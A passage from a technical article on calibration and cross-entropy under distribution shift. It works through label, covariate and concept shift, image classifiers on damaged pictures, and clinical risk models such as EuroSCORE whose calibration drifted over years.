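The base rate can also drop to 20 per cent because B's likely events become less common. If they make up 12.5 per cent of all events, the new base rate is $0.125(0.9)+0.875(0.1)=0.20$. This is covariate shift, since the probability of the outcome given each input stays the same.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 20% |
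| Share of events with forecast 0.9 | 26% | 12.5% |
| Share of those that happen | 69% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Calibration error | 0.108 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy after the base-rate correction | 0.252 | 0.394 |

Accuracy and both versions of cross-entropy are the same in both columns, but the correction that repairs B's probabilities in the first makes them worse in the second, where they were already right. Unlike calibration error, AUC holds steady in the first column, where B's probabilities become misleading, and drops in the second, because a population with fewer likely events has fewer easy pairs to rank.

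A change in AUC larger than chance would produce rules out pure label shift, as Tasche notes, but a steady AUC doesn't prove label shift. The share of high forecasts is another clue, available before any outcomes are known. Flores and colleagues also suggest considering causes. If a model diagnoses a disease that patients already have, the disease produces the symptoms, so label shift is a natural assumption when the disease becomes rarer. If the model forecasts a future event from a patient's present condition, a stable link from inputs to outcomes is more plausible.

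### How covariate shift can break calibration

Tasche calls covariate shift "rather benign in principle", because a model that gives the correct probability for every input needs no adjustment. B's harder cases were an example of this. But few real models are correct for every input, and *Shift Happens* (2021) warns that any model that isn't can do worse after a covariate shift.

B itself may be calibrated only on average. Imagine that the events it puts at 0.9 come in two equally common kinds, one with a true probability of 0.98 and the other with 0.82, and that the events it puts at 0.1 mirror them. The average behind the forecast of 0.9 is exactly 0.9. If the less certain kind grows to three quarters of each group, the frequency becomes

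$$0.25(0.98)+0.75(0.82)=0.86.$$

B's calibration error rises from 0 to 0.04 and its cross-entropy from 0.325 to 0.413, although no event of either kind has become more or less likely. A forecaster who told the two kinds apart would have stayed calibrated. B had grouping loss all along because it did not tell them apart, but this did not affect its calibration until the mix of the two kinds changed.

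Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that a shift leaves a model's calibration unchanged exactly when the average true probability among inputs that share a forecast stays the same. The inputs themselves may change a great deal. In their example, the input is a single number drawn from a bell curve whose centre moves from −0.5 to 0.5. Both the forecast and the true probability depend only on the number's distance from zero, so the model is equally miscalibrated before and after the shift, with events forecast at 0.75 happening half the time.

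An analyst who can see which inputs have become more common can correct the forecasts using only old outcomes. In the example with two kinds of event, the less certain kind has grown from a half to three quarters of each group, so each old case of that kind gets a weight of 1.5 and each old case of the other kind gets 0.5. The weighted frequency in the old data is then 0.86, which is what B should now forecast. Dong and colleagues note that such weights become unstable when inputs that are now common were rare in the old data, because the result then depends on a handful of cases.

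The label "covariate shift" also depends on what counts as an input. If nobody recorded the feature that separates the two kinds, the same change would look like concept shift. Events with identical records would happen 90 per cent of the time in one period and 86 per cent in the next, and nobody could find the reason by reweighting the old records.

### Recalibrate, retrain or accept

After the label shift, recalibration recovers everything that B lost relative to the best possible forecasts. After the concept shift, it lowers the cross-entropy from 0.765 to 0.611, still far above the original 0.325. When the cases get harder, B remains calibrated, so recalibration doesn't help.

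B's forecasts and outcomes alone can't show whether retraining would recover the rest, because they would look the same after either of two changes that cut its accuracy to 70 per cent. In the first, every likely event now has a probability of 0.7 and every unlikely one 0.3, so a new model could do no better than a recalibrated B, with a cross-entropy of 0.611. In the second, three quarters of the events behave as before, but a recognisable quarter have reversed, so that B's 0.9 should be 0.1 and its 0.1 should be 0.9. B's accuracy is again $0.75(0.9)+0.25(0.1)=0.7$, but a new model that learned the reversal would get back to 0.325.

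*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) splits the log loss into two terms. The first is the divergence between the model's probability and the true one for each input, which training can reduce. The second is the entropy of the outcomes given the inputs, which training can't reduce. The paper illustrates the second term with pictures labeled "dog" or "cat" by coin toss, where even perfect training on the right data leaves the loss at its maximum. Since nobody observes the true probabilities, the practical test is to fit a trial model to some recent outcomes and score it on the rest. If it does no better than the recalibrated old model, the inputs may not contain the information needed to predict the outcomes, and the choice is between finding new inputs and accepting a higher loss.

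In the table, the harder cases and the underconfident forecaster both show higher cross-entropy and a calibration error of 0 after the change, but their forecasts differ. With harder cases, 40 per cent of B's forecasts moved to 0.5, so the forecasts implied the higher loss before the outcomes were known. The underconfident forecaster issued the same forecasts as before, and accuracy fell because the events being forecast changed. In that case a trial model is worth fitting, even though there is no calibration error to correct.

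Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, use a similar comparison for AUC. As in the simulation of ECE's noise floor, they draw artificial outcomes from the model's own forecasts for the new patients. The AUC on these outcomes is a benchmark, the AUC the model would have if its forecasts were right. In one simulation, a model's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 among patients who were more alike, but the benchmark was about 0.89, so the fall came from the change in patients rather than from a fault in the model. In another, the AUC stayed at 0.92 while the benchmark rose to 0.96. The patients had become more varied, which should have made them easier to rank, but the model's inputs had become less informative, and the two changes offset each other in the AUC.

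The constants fitted when recalibrating with Platt scaling help identify the fault. B's label shift gives a slope $a$ of 1 and an intercept $b$ of −1.39, while its concept shift gives a slope of 0.39 and an intercept of 0. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) recommends changing only the intercept if it is off but the slope and AUC are stable, and considering a refit if the slope and AUC have also deteriorated. The review *Learning from drops* gives similar advice for cancer models.

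Ma and colleagues tested the first part of this on American school surveys. Their model used 14 answers from 2015 to estimate whether a student had attempted suicide in the past year. Its AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 through 2023 and its calibration slope stayed close to 1, but it overestimated the risk in three of the four later surveys. Two opposing changes produced this pattern, which looks like label shift. Between 2015 and 2023, changes in the students' answers should have raised the rate of attempts by 1.9 percentage points, while a weaker link between answers and attempts lowered it by 1.0. Adjusting the model's intercept can correct the net error even if nobody knows how the causes combined.

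Refitting the whole model needs far more data than changing the intercept. With 250 new records, which contained only about 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04 compared with keeping the old model. Changing the intercept gave a better AUC and Brier score than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey, and in almost all repetitions with 1,000 records.

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) found the same trade-off when predicting deaths within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. Updating the intercept every quarter lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113. Re-estimating all 15 of the model's parameters from one quarter's data left the Brier score at 0.118 and cut the AUC from 0.603 to 0.570. Re-estimating them from the latest eight quarters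 also lowered the Brier score to 0.113, but only brought the AUC back to 0.602.

An unnecessary update can also make a model worse. The 2015 school model was still well calibrated in 2021, and Ma and colleagues found that updating it with small samples that year mainly added noise.

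## Image classifiers on progressively damaged pictures

Researchers can create a shift on purpose by damaging test pictures. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so experimenters can choose the strength of the blur and still know the correct label. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for such experiments in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They applied 16 kinds of damage, including blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at five strengths each, and tested classifiers on all 80 damaged versions of each dataset. They hoped confidence would fall as much as accuracy did, as forecaster B's did when 40 per cent of its events became coin tosses.

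The experiments used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, and compared several ways of getting probabilities from each. One method used the network as trained, and another added temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on undamaged pictures. *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network and averages the forecasts from 128 runs. An *ensemble* averages the forecasts of ten networks that start training from different random weights.

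The tables in the paper's appendix give quartiles of the scores across the damaged versions. A quarter of the versions scored better than the lower quartile, and a quarter scored worse than the upper one.

| Pictures and method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Cross-entropy, lower quartile | Cross-entropy, median | Cross-entropy, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
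| CIFAR-10, as trained | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.578 | 1.120 | 2.356 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.473 | 0.871 | 1.685 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.446 | 0.771 | 1.684 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.342 | 0.653 | 1.543 |
| ImageNet, as trained | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 1.859 | 2.912 | 4.305 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 1.848 | 2.837 | 4.186 |
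| ImageNet, dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 1.957 | 3.046 | 4.567 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 1.621 | 2.446 | 3.661 |

The original labels for the CIFAR-10 cross-entropy quartiles are in reverse order, evidently by mistake. The quartiles for cross-entropy and expected calibration error may also come from different kinds of damage.

Accuracy, cross-entropy, the Brier score and ECE all tended to get worse as the damage increased. The scaled CIFAR-10 network had an ECE of 0.022 at the lower quartile but 0.180 at the upper one, so on a quarter of the damaged versions its confidence was off by 18 percentage points or more. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration after a shift. The scaled networks still beat the unscaled ones on both measures in every column, but scaling did not keep the error as low as it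 had been on undamaged pictures.

On ImageNet, dropout cut the median ECE from the plain network's 0.102 to 0.043 but had the worst cross-entropy of the four methods at every quartile, so the two scores ranked dropout and the plain network in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble ranked third of the four on ECE at the lower quartile but first on cross-entropy. On both sets of pictures, the four methods ranked in the same order by median Brier score as by cross-entropy.

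The ensemble had the lowest cross-entropy at every quartile. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary ones under medium or heavy damage, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come merely from size. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

Handwritten digits were an exception. The best method on heavily rotated or displaced digits was *stochastic variational inference*, which learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights. It had been the least accurate method on ordinary digits. Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger problems.

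### What averaging does to each score

An ensemble has a guarantee on cross-entropy. If two networks give probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$ to what actually happened, then

$$-\ln\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}\;\le\;\frac{-\ln f_1-\ln f_2}{2},$$

because the curve of $-\ln f$ bends upwards. The averaged forecast never scores worse than the networks do on average, and the gain is largest when one of them is confidently wrong. If they give 0.001 and 0.4 to an event that happens, their losses are 6.91 and 0.92, which average 3.91. The averaged forecast of 0.2005 has a loss of 1.61.

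Averaging networks' forecasts can raise calibration error even when it lowers cross-entropy. Suppose half of all events happen and two calibrated networks each forecast 0.8 or 0.2, making their mistakes independently. When both forecast 0.8, the average is also 0.8, but the event happens 94 per cent of the time because their agreement is stronger evidence than either forecast alone. The average is therefore underconfident when the networks agree. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. Overall, averaging raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.096, while cross-entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.429. This underconfidence may explain why the CIFAR-10 ensemble had a higher ECE than the scaled network under light damage but a lower one under heavy damage, where it would offset the networks' tendency to be overconfident.

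### Clicks on adverts

Ovadia and colleagues also tested a yes-or-no task, predicting whether someone would click on an advert. The data came from the advertising company Criteo and contained 37 million examples, about a quarter of them clicks. Each example had 13 numbers and 26 categories. To create a shift, the researchers gave each category a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one, roughly imitating how category codes appear and disappear over time.

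The table shows medians over the levels of shift and, for comparison, the scores of a forecaster who always says 25 per cent. The published Brier scores appear to add the squared errors for "click" and "no click", so the table gives half their values.

| Method | ECE | Cross-entropy | Normalised cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.097 | 0.788 | 1.40 | 0.193 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.829 | 1.47 | 0.196 |
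| Dropout | 0.085 | 0.577 | 1.03 | 0.187 |
| Ensemble | 0.100 | 0.552 | 0.98 | 0.183 |
| Always 25% | 0 | 0.562 | 1.00 | 0.188 |

The plain network and the ensemble have almost the same ECE, but the ensemble's cross-entropy is 30 per cent lower. Similarly, forecasters C and D had similar average gaps but very different penalties for their most extreme mistakes. The plain network also did worse than the constant forecast on every measure, although its cross-entropy before the shift was better, at about 0.5 compared with 0.562. ECE alone would not have shown that the ensemble was about as good as the constant forecast and that the plain network was much worse.

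Temperature scaling made all three scores worse, possibly because the network was slightly underconfident on the original data. In that case, the fitted temperature would have been below 1 and made the forecasts more extreme before the shift made them less reliable.

Variational inference failed completely here. Its ECE was 0.254 and its cross-entropy 7.479 at every quartile, which fits a network that forecast almost zero for every advert. Such forecasts would be wrong by only about 25 percentage points on average, but the cross-entropy was 13 times that of the constant forecast.

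The researchers split the Brier score into its components and found that most of its rise under shift came from miscalibration. The ensemble lost resolution faster than any other method. Once they randomised more than 60 per cent of the categories, dropout overtook the ensemble on the Brier score.

### Newer architectures

Two years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. They used ImageNet, 75 damaged versions of it and three other collections. One of the three contained drawings and sculptures, and another contained photographs chosen because a ResNet had misclassified them. They calculated ECE with 100 equal-mass bins.

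The best-calibrated families included the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets are built on. Errors and ECE generally still grew with damage, as in 2019, but ECE grew so slowly in these families that Minderer and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy would matter more in practice. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean pictures but better calibrated on badly damaged ones.

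They also found that the architectures that were best calibrated on familiar pictures were best calibrated on unfamiliar ones. This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues because the 2019 experiment compared ways of getting probabilities from one network design, while the 2021 experiment compared designs. A method such as temperature scaling can fit the familiar data closely without making the network any more robust.

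Minderer and colleagues pretrained one ResNet design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures and found ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling. With 40,000 test pictures and 100 bins, sampling noise alone could give a calibrated classifier that gets a fifth of the pictures wrong an ECE as high as 0.016. Much of each score may therefore be noise, which would hide a modest effect of pretraining on more pictures.

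Cross-entropy and the Brier score followed the error rate so closely across the models that the researchers subtracted the error rate's effect to see what remained. Accuracy mattered more than calibration in a test that imitated medical diagnosis, where the user could refer an uncertain case to someone else for a fixed penalty. A large ViT had an error rate of 11.8 per cent and an ECE of 0.017, while a small one had an error rate of 19.4 per cent and an ECE of 0.010. The large one incurred a lower total penalty at every combination of penalties and referral rates tested.

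### When calibration error falls with accuracy

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different pattern in three designs from 2022 and 2023: ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. They compared these with a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer on ImageNet, using 19 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, and two collections of new photographs. They calculated ECE with 15 equal-mass bins.

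On undamaged pictures, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt got 86.2 per cent right with an ECE of 0.094, and the ViT got 81.8 per cent right with an ECE of 0.038. The newer models were underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021.

As damage increased, the newer models became less accurate and their ECE fell. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure. On these photographs, the newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original pictures, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

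Recalibration helped less as the damage grew, and sometimes made calibration worse. At the two strongest levels of damage, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on the photographs chosen to fool a ResNet. It usually still helped the older ResNet and ViT.

Both results follow from the kind of underconfidence calculated earlier for a forecaster who said 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives every guess the same confidence and is right equally often whether it guesses yes or no. The first row below is close to ConvNeXt's performance on clean pictures, and the other rows are invented. The last three columns show values at 0.67, the temperature that fits the clean data.

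| Damage | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Cross-entropy | Scaled confidence | Scaled calibration error | Scaled cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.431 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Light | 80% | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.514 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.501 |
| Moderate | 72% | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.597 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.596 |
| Severe | 62% | 0.62 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.671 |

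As damage increases, the unscaled classifier's confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy, so the initial gap between them closes. Its cross-entropy still rises by more than half because it makes more mistakes. The scaled classifier starts without a gap and becomes overconfident. Under severe damage, scaling makes both calibration error and cross-entropy worse.

When ECE falls, the model's confidence is a better estimate of how often it is right at that level of damage. The forecasts may still be no more useful, and the model's confidence may still respond incorrectly to damage. If accuracy in the table fell further, it would drop below the model's confidence and ECE would rise again.

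Minderer and colleagues had seen this in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only one in their study trained with *label smoothing*. Label smoothing replaces the training labels of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme numbers, which makes a network less confident. The family's ECE fell as damage increased, but after temperature scaling on clean pictures it rose, as in every other family. They described such models as "simply biased towards a high level of distribution shift". In a separate experiment, they trained networks with different amounts of smoothing. The amount that gave the lowest ECE before scaling depended on the strength of the damage, but after scaling, networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength.

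Scaling on clean data therefore tests whether a falling ECE comes from an initial bias. Bias is only part of the explanation for the newer models. Hekler and colleagues report that after recalibration these models still had a lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shifts, and that damage to the pictures pushed them less towards overconfidence. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even on badly damaged pictures.

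The advantage carried over only partly to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, a ResNet and a ViT on 10,015 pictures of skin lesions, then damaged the test pictures in 15 ways. This time, ECE rose with the error rate in all four models. The researchers suspect the earlier pattern came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs rather than from the architecture. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy of the four on the damaged pictures.

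### Natural shifts in eight tasks

Artificial damage may be a poor guide to the changes classifiers meet in use, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used natural shifts in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks and combined five training methods with ten recalibration methods. Two of the tasks had yes-or-no answers. In one, the models learned from tissue slides at three hospitals and then classified slides from two others, where laboratories stained the tissue differently. In the other, the models judged whether chest X-rays showed signs of disease, and the test X-rays came from another collection with different scanners, patients and disease rates.

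The most effective recalibration for single models used photographs of textures, which had nothing to do with the task. The researchers added about one for every ten ordinary pictures in the familiar validation data, labelled each texture photograph with equal probabilities for all classes, and fitted a temperature or another correction to the mixture. Across the tasks, this gave the best ECE and Brier scores after the shift, but on several tasks it raised ECE on familiar data.

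A yes-or-no example shows where this trade-off comes from. A calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.9 in every guess. If the texture pictures also get 0.9, but their labels say 0.5, the best single confidence for the mixture is

$$\frac{0.9+0.1(0.5)}{1.1}=0.864.$$

With the fitted temperature of 1.19, calibration error on familiar data rises from 0 to 0.036 and cross-entropy from 0.325 to 0.331. If a shift then cuts accuracy to 80 per cent while the classifier's confidence stays the same, the correction lowers calibration error from 0.100 to 0.064 and cross-entropy from 0.545 to 0.516. Whether the correction is worth using therefore depends on how likely a shift is. A method that always lowered confidence would look equally good if researchers tested it only where models were overconfident.

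Without recalibration, the best training method combined label smoothing with a second penalty on confident forecasts. After the shift, it gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. With recalibration, no training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

They also fine-tuned *foundation models*, large networks pretrained on broad data for other developers to adapt. These were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whatever the recalibration method. A comparison of equally large networks with and without pretraining suggested that the better calibration came from pretraining rather than size.

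Ensembles of three classifiers had lower ECE and Brier scores under shift than their members did on average. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better on shifted data, while scaling the average worked better on unshifted data. The two calibrated networks above suggest that this is because averaging calibrated members produces an underconfident ensemble, which helps offset the overconfidence that a shift causes. Scaling the average removes that underconfidence. Adding texture pictures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because the pictures and the averaging both lowered confidence.

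### How the 2019 findings have held up

The 2019 finding that has held up best is that a correction fitted to familiar data does not ensure calibration on unfamiliar data. Hekler and colleagues found the same in newer networks, where the correction could do harm, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports it in foundation models for satellite and aerial pictures. In one of these models, under moderately heavy simulated cloud, temperature scaling barely changed ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403. The temperature had been fitted to clear pictures, so it contained no information about cloud. Ensembles reduced the error, but much of it remained. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that tends to be less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud with similar accuracy.

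Calibration gets worse along with accuracy, though not always in models that start out underconfident. The good results for ensembles have held up better than this pattern, and Roschewitz and colleagues' tests on natural shifts support them more strongly than further tests on damaged photographs would.

The two kinds of score also still rank methods differently. *TrustMix* (2026) introduces a recalibration method and tests it on the most heavily damaged versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with two network designs for each. The method had the lowest ECE, or one statistically tied with the lowest, in every case, although it was fitted only on undamaged pictures. Other methods had lower cross-entropy for some combinations of dataset and network.

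## Hospital and loan risk models followed for years

Researchers can't control how patients, treatments or borrowers change, so they have to keep comparing a risk model's forecasts with actual outcomes to find out how it performs over time. When they blur a photograph to test an image model, they choose the shift themselves and know that the label stays the same.

### Seven kidney-injury models over nine years

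Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict hospital patients' risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. The models included a random forest, a neural network and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

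All seven models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with an AUC of roughly 0.75, but their forecasts became too high. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent over the period. Healthier patients are unlikely to explain the fall, because patients were getting older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

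Davis and colleagues compared predicted with observed risk overall, then identified the ranges of forecasts in which the two agreed and counted the admissions in those ranges. The random forest and the neural network did best on both measures. Their well-calibrated ranges covered more admissions, and their overprediction stayed small and stable while that of the regression models grew. Overprediction in general followed the falling rate of kidney injury. The differences between models appeared when the links between inputs and outcomes changed.

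Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, repeats the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. Again every model kept its discrimination and lost calibration. This time a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest, so the newer kinds of model were not the only ones that drifted less. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite ranking, in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated in later periods while tree-based models gave forecasts that were too extreme.

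### EuroSCORE and the falling risk of heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent, but the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent. AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 but did not steadily decline.

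Over time, the patients having surgery were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their predicted risks. Surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare improved at the same time, so patients with a given predicted risk were less likely to die. These improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on frail patients. If the ratio of actual to predicted deaths had stayed at its starting level, mortality would have risen to about 5.6 per cent, twice the actual rate.

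A simplified calculation illustrates what cross-entropy would show. Suppose every patient had received the average prediction for the period. The cross-entropies at the start and the end would be

$$\begin{aligned}
-0.041\ln 0.056-0.959\ln 0.944&=0.173\\
-0.028\ln 0.076-0.972\ln 0.924&=0.149
\end{aligned}$$

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average prediction | 5.6% | 7.6% |
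| Calibration error | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.173 | 0.149 |
| Cross-entropy of always forecasting the observed rate | 0.171 | 0.128 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| Brier score | 0.040 | 0.030 |

Cross-entropy improved by 14 per cent and the Brier score by a quarter, although the calibration error more than tripled. Deaths became rarer, which lowered both scores by more than the worsening forecasts raised them. The normalised score, which divides the model's cross-entropy by that of the base rate for the same period, shows that the forecasts got worse. The loss from miscalibration rose from 0.002 at the start to 0.021 at the end.

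EuroSCORE's actual forecasts differed between patients and ranked them well, so its real cross-entropies would have been different, and its normalised score may have stayed below 1. Its ECE still has a minimum, because the average absolute gap between forecasts and observed rates across bins can't be smaller than the gap between the overall average forecast and the overall observed rate. That overall gap was 0.048 at the end of the period, so EuroSCORE's ECE must have been at least 0.048, however the forecasts were spread or binned.

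### Calibration intercept and slope

ECE shows the size of an error but not its direction. Researchers who test clinical models usually report a calibration intercept and a calibration slope instead. Both come from fitting Platt scaling to the new outcomes, which changes a forecast's logit from $z$ to $az+b$, where $a$ is the slope and $b$ is the intercept. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

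A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close together. The review *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100 per cent for patients whose real risk is 75 per cent, and near zero for patients whose real risk is 25 per cent. If the forecasts are 0.99 and 0.01, the slope is $\ln 3/\ln 99=0.24$. When the intercept is zero, the slope is 1 divided by the temperature in temperature scaling.

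The intercept measures whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall, which clinical researchers call *calibration in the large*. To measure it, an analyst fixes the slope at 1 and fits only $b$. A negative value means that the model overpredicts. For the averages in the EuroSCORE illustration, the intercept goes from −0.33 to −1.05. An intercept of −1.05 multiplies the odds by 0.35, so a forecast of 10 per cent would mean a real risk of about 3.7 per cent. A surgeon who refused to operate when the forecast was above 10 per cent would turn away some patients whose real risk was far below that limit.

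If the analyst fits both numbers together, the intercept gives the correction for a forecast of exactly 0.5, where $z$ is zero, and no longer measures the overall level. Few patients may have a forecast near 0.5.

The two faults can behave differently from place to place. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of hospital deaths from Covid-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average slope was 0.50, which corrects a forecast of 0.9 to 0.75 if the intercept is zero. In a new group, the slope would probably lie between 0.34 and 0.66, so the forecasts would almost certainly be too extreme. The overall level was much less predictable. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, but in a new group it could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model could expect to make its forecasts less extreme, but it would need local outcomes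 to know whether to raise or lower them overall.

A calibration slope above 1 means that the forecasts were too moderate, but it doesn't show whether they were too high on average. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* misreads a slope of 1.567 in a study of dialysis patients as a sign of "severe overestimation".

The intercept and slope can also look perfect when a model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to three equally large groups, in which the event happens 25, 40 and 85 per cent of the time. The errors are +0.05, −0.10 and +0.05. They add up to zero, and so do their products with the forecasts' logits, so the best fit has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The true calibration error is nevertheless 0.067, and grouping the forecasts into ten equal-width bins would reveal the problem.

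Small samples affect the intercept much less than they affect ECE. ECE rises when a monitoring window gets shorter, but a calibrated model's intercept stays close to zero on average because chance errors in opposite directions cancel. The hospital model that forecasts 0.09 when the risk is 0.07 has an intercept of about −0.27. With 500 patients, a calibrated model has an intercept that low or lower in about 9 per cent of windows, whereas its ECE reached the faulty model's average in about a quarter of them. With 5,000 patients, −0.27 is almost five standard errors from zero.

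Even so, 500 patients are too few for a reliable result. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At a risk of 7 per cent, that means roughly 1,400 to 2,900 patients.

### Steady weights and a changing level in Silesia

Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, used the intercept and slope to examine how a model's performance declines over time. Their study covered 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, between 2010 and 2020. About 43 per cent of the admissions ended in death. They divided the admissions into five consecutive periods of equal size. They fitted a model to the first period and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on.

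The AUC on each new period was between 0.75 and 0.80, and the slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.19. But in the last period the model overestimated mortality, predicting 44.4 per cent when 40.5 per cent of patients died. The intercept was −0.204, which, with a slope of 1, lowers a forecast of 0.5 to 0.45 but a forecast of 0.9 only to 0.88.

The steady slope is surprising because the association with death changed over time for 22 of the 48 characteristics that Liberski and colleagues examined. High blood pressure was associated with a lower risk of death in the first period and a higher risk afterwards, while the share of admissions with it recorded rose from 37.5 to 61.1 per cent. Much of the change in these associations came from changes in the patients and in the units that took part. The number of units contributing records fell from 29 to 15, and only 12 characteristics still showed a change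 after the researchers adjusted for the unit. A model that uses many characteristics together can evidently keep a steady slope despite considerable change in their individual associations with death.

The study tested each model only on the period straight after its training data, so it doesn't show how a model from 2010 would have performed in 2020. The fall in mortality also depends on how the researchers classified 756 admissions in the last period, whose main outcome code nobody could explain. They counted these patients as survivors because other entries recorded an improvement and a good general condition. That seems right, but without those admissions, mortality in the period would have been about 48 per cent, and the intercept might no longer have shown overprediction.

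The slope can change too. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a thyroid cancer model that kept an AUC of nearly 0.90 on patients from elsewhere, but its slope was 0.304 and only 61 per cent of the predicted events happened. Changing only the intercept would have left the forecasts far too extreme.

### When a calibration shift doesn't change decisions

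A hospital that uses a model only to trigger alerts may care less about the exact probabilities. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied models at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a centre for heart disease and diabetes. For each hospital, they trained separate models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and tested them on later years, up to 2021.

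AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.98, with no significant differences between years. At the community hospital, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at high forecasts. The sepsis curve also shifted slightly at the other hospital. ECE did not clearly increase for any of the six models. This may be because few patients have high forecasts when a condition is rare. If one patient in fifty has a forecast that is 20 percentage points off, those patients add at most 0.004 to the ECE.

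To see whether the shift mattered, the researchers used *decision curve analysis*, which measures the value of acting whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold $t$. The *net benefit* is

$$\text{NB}(t)=\frac{\text{true alarms}}{N}-\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N},$$

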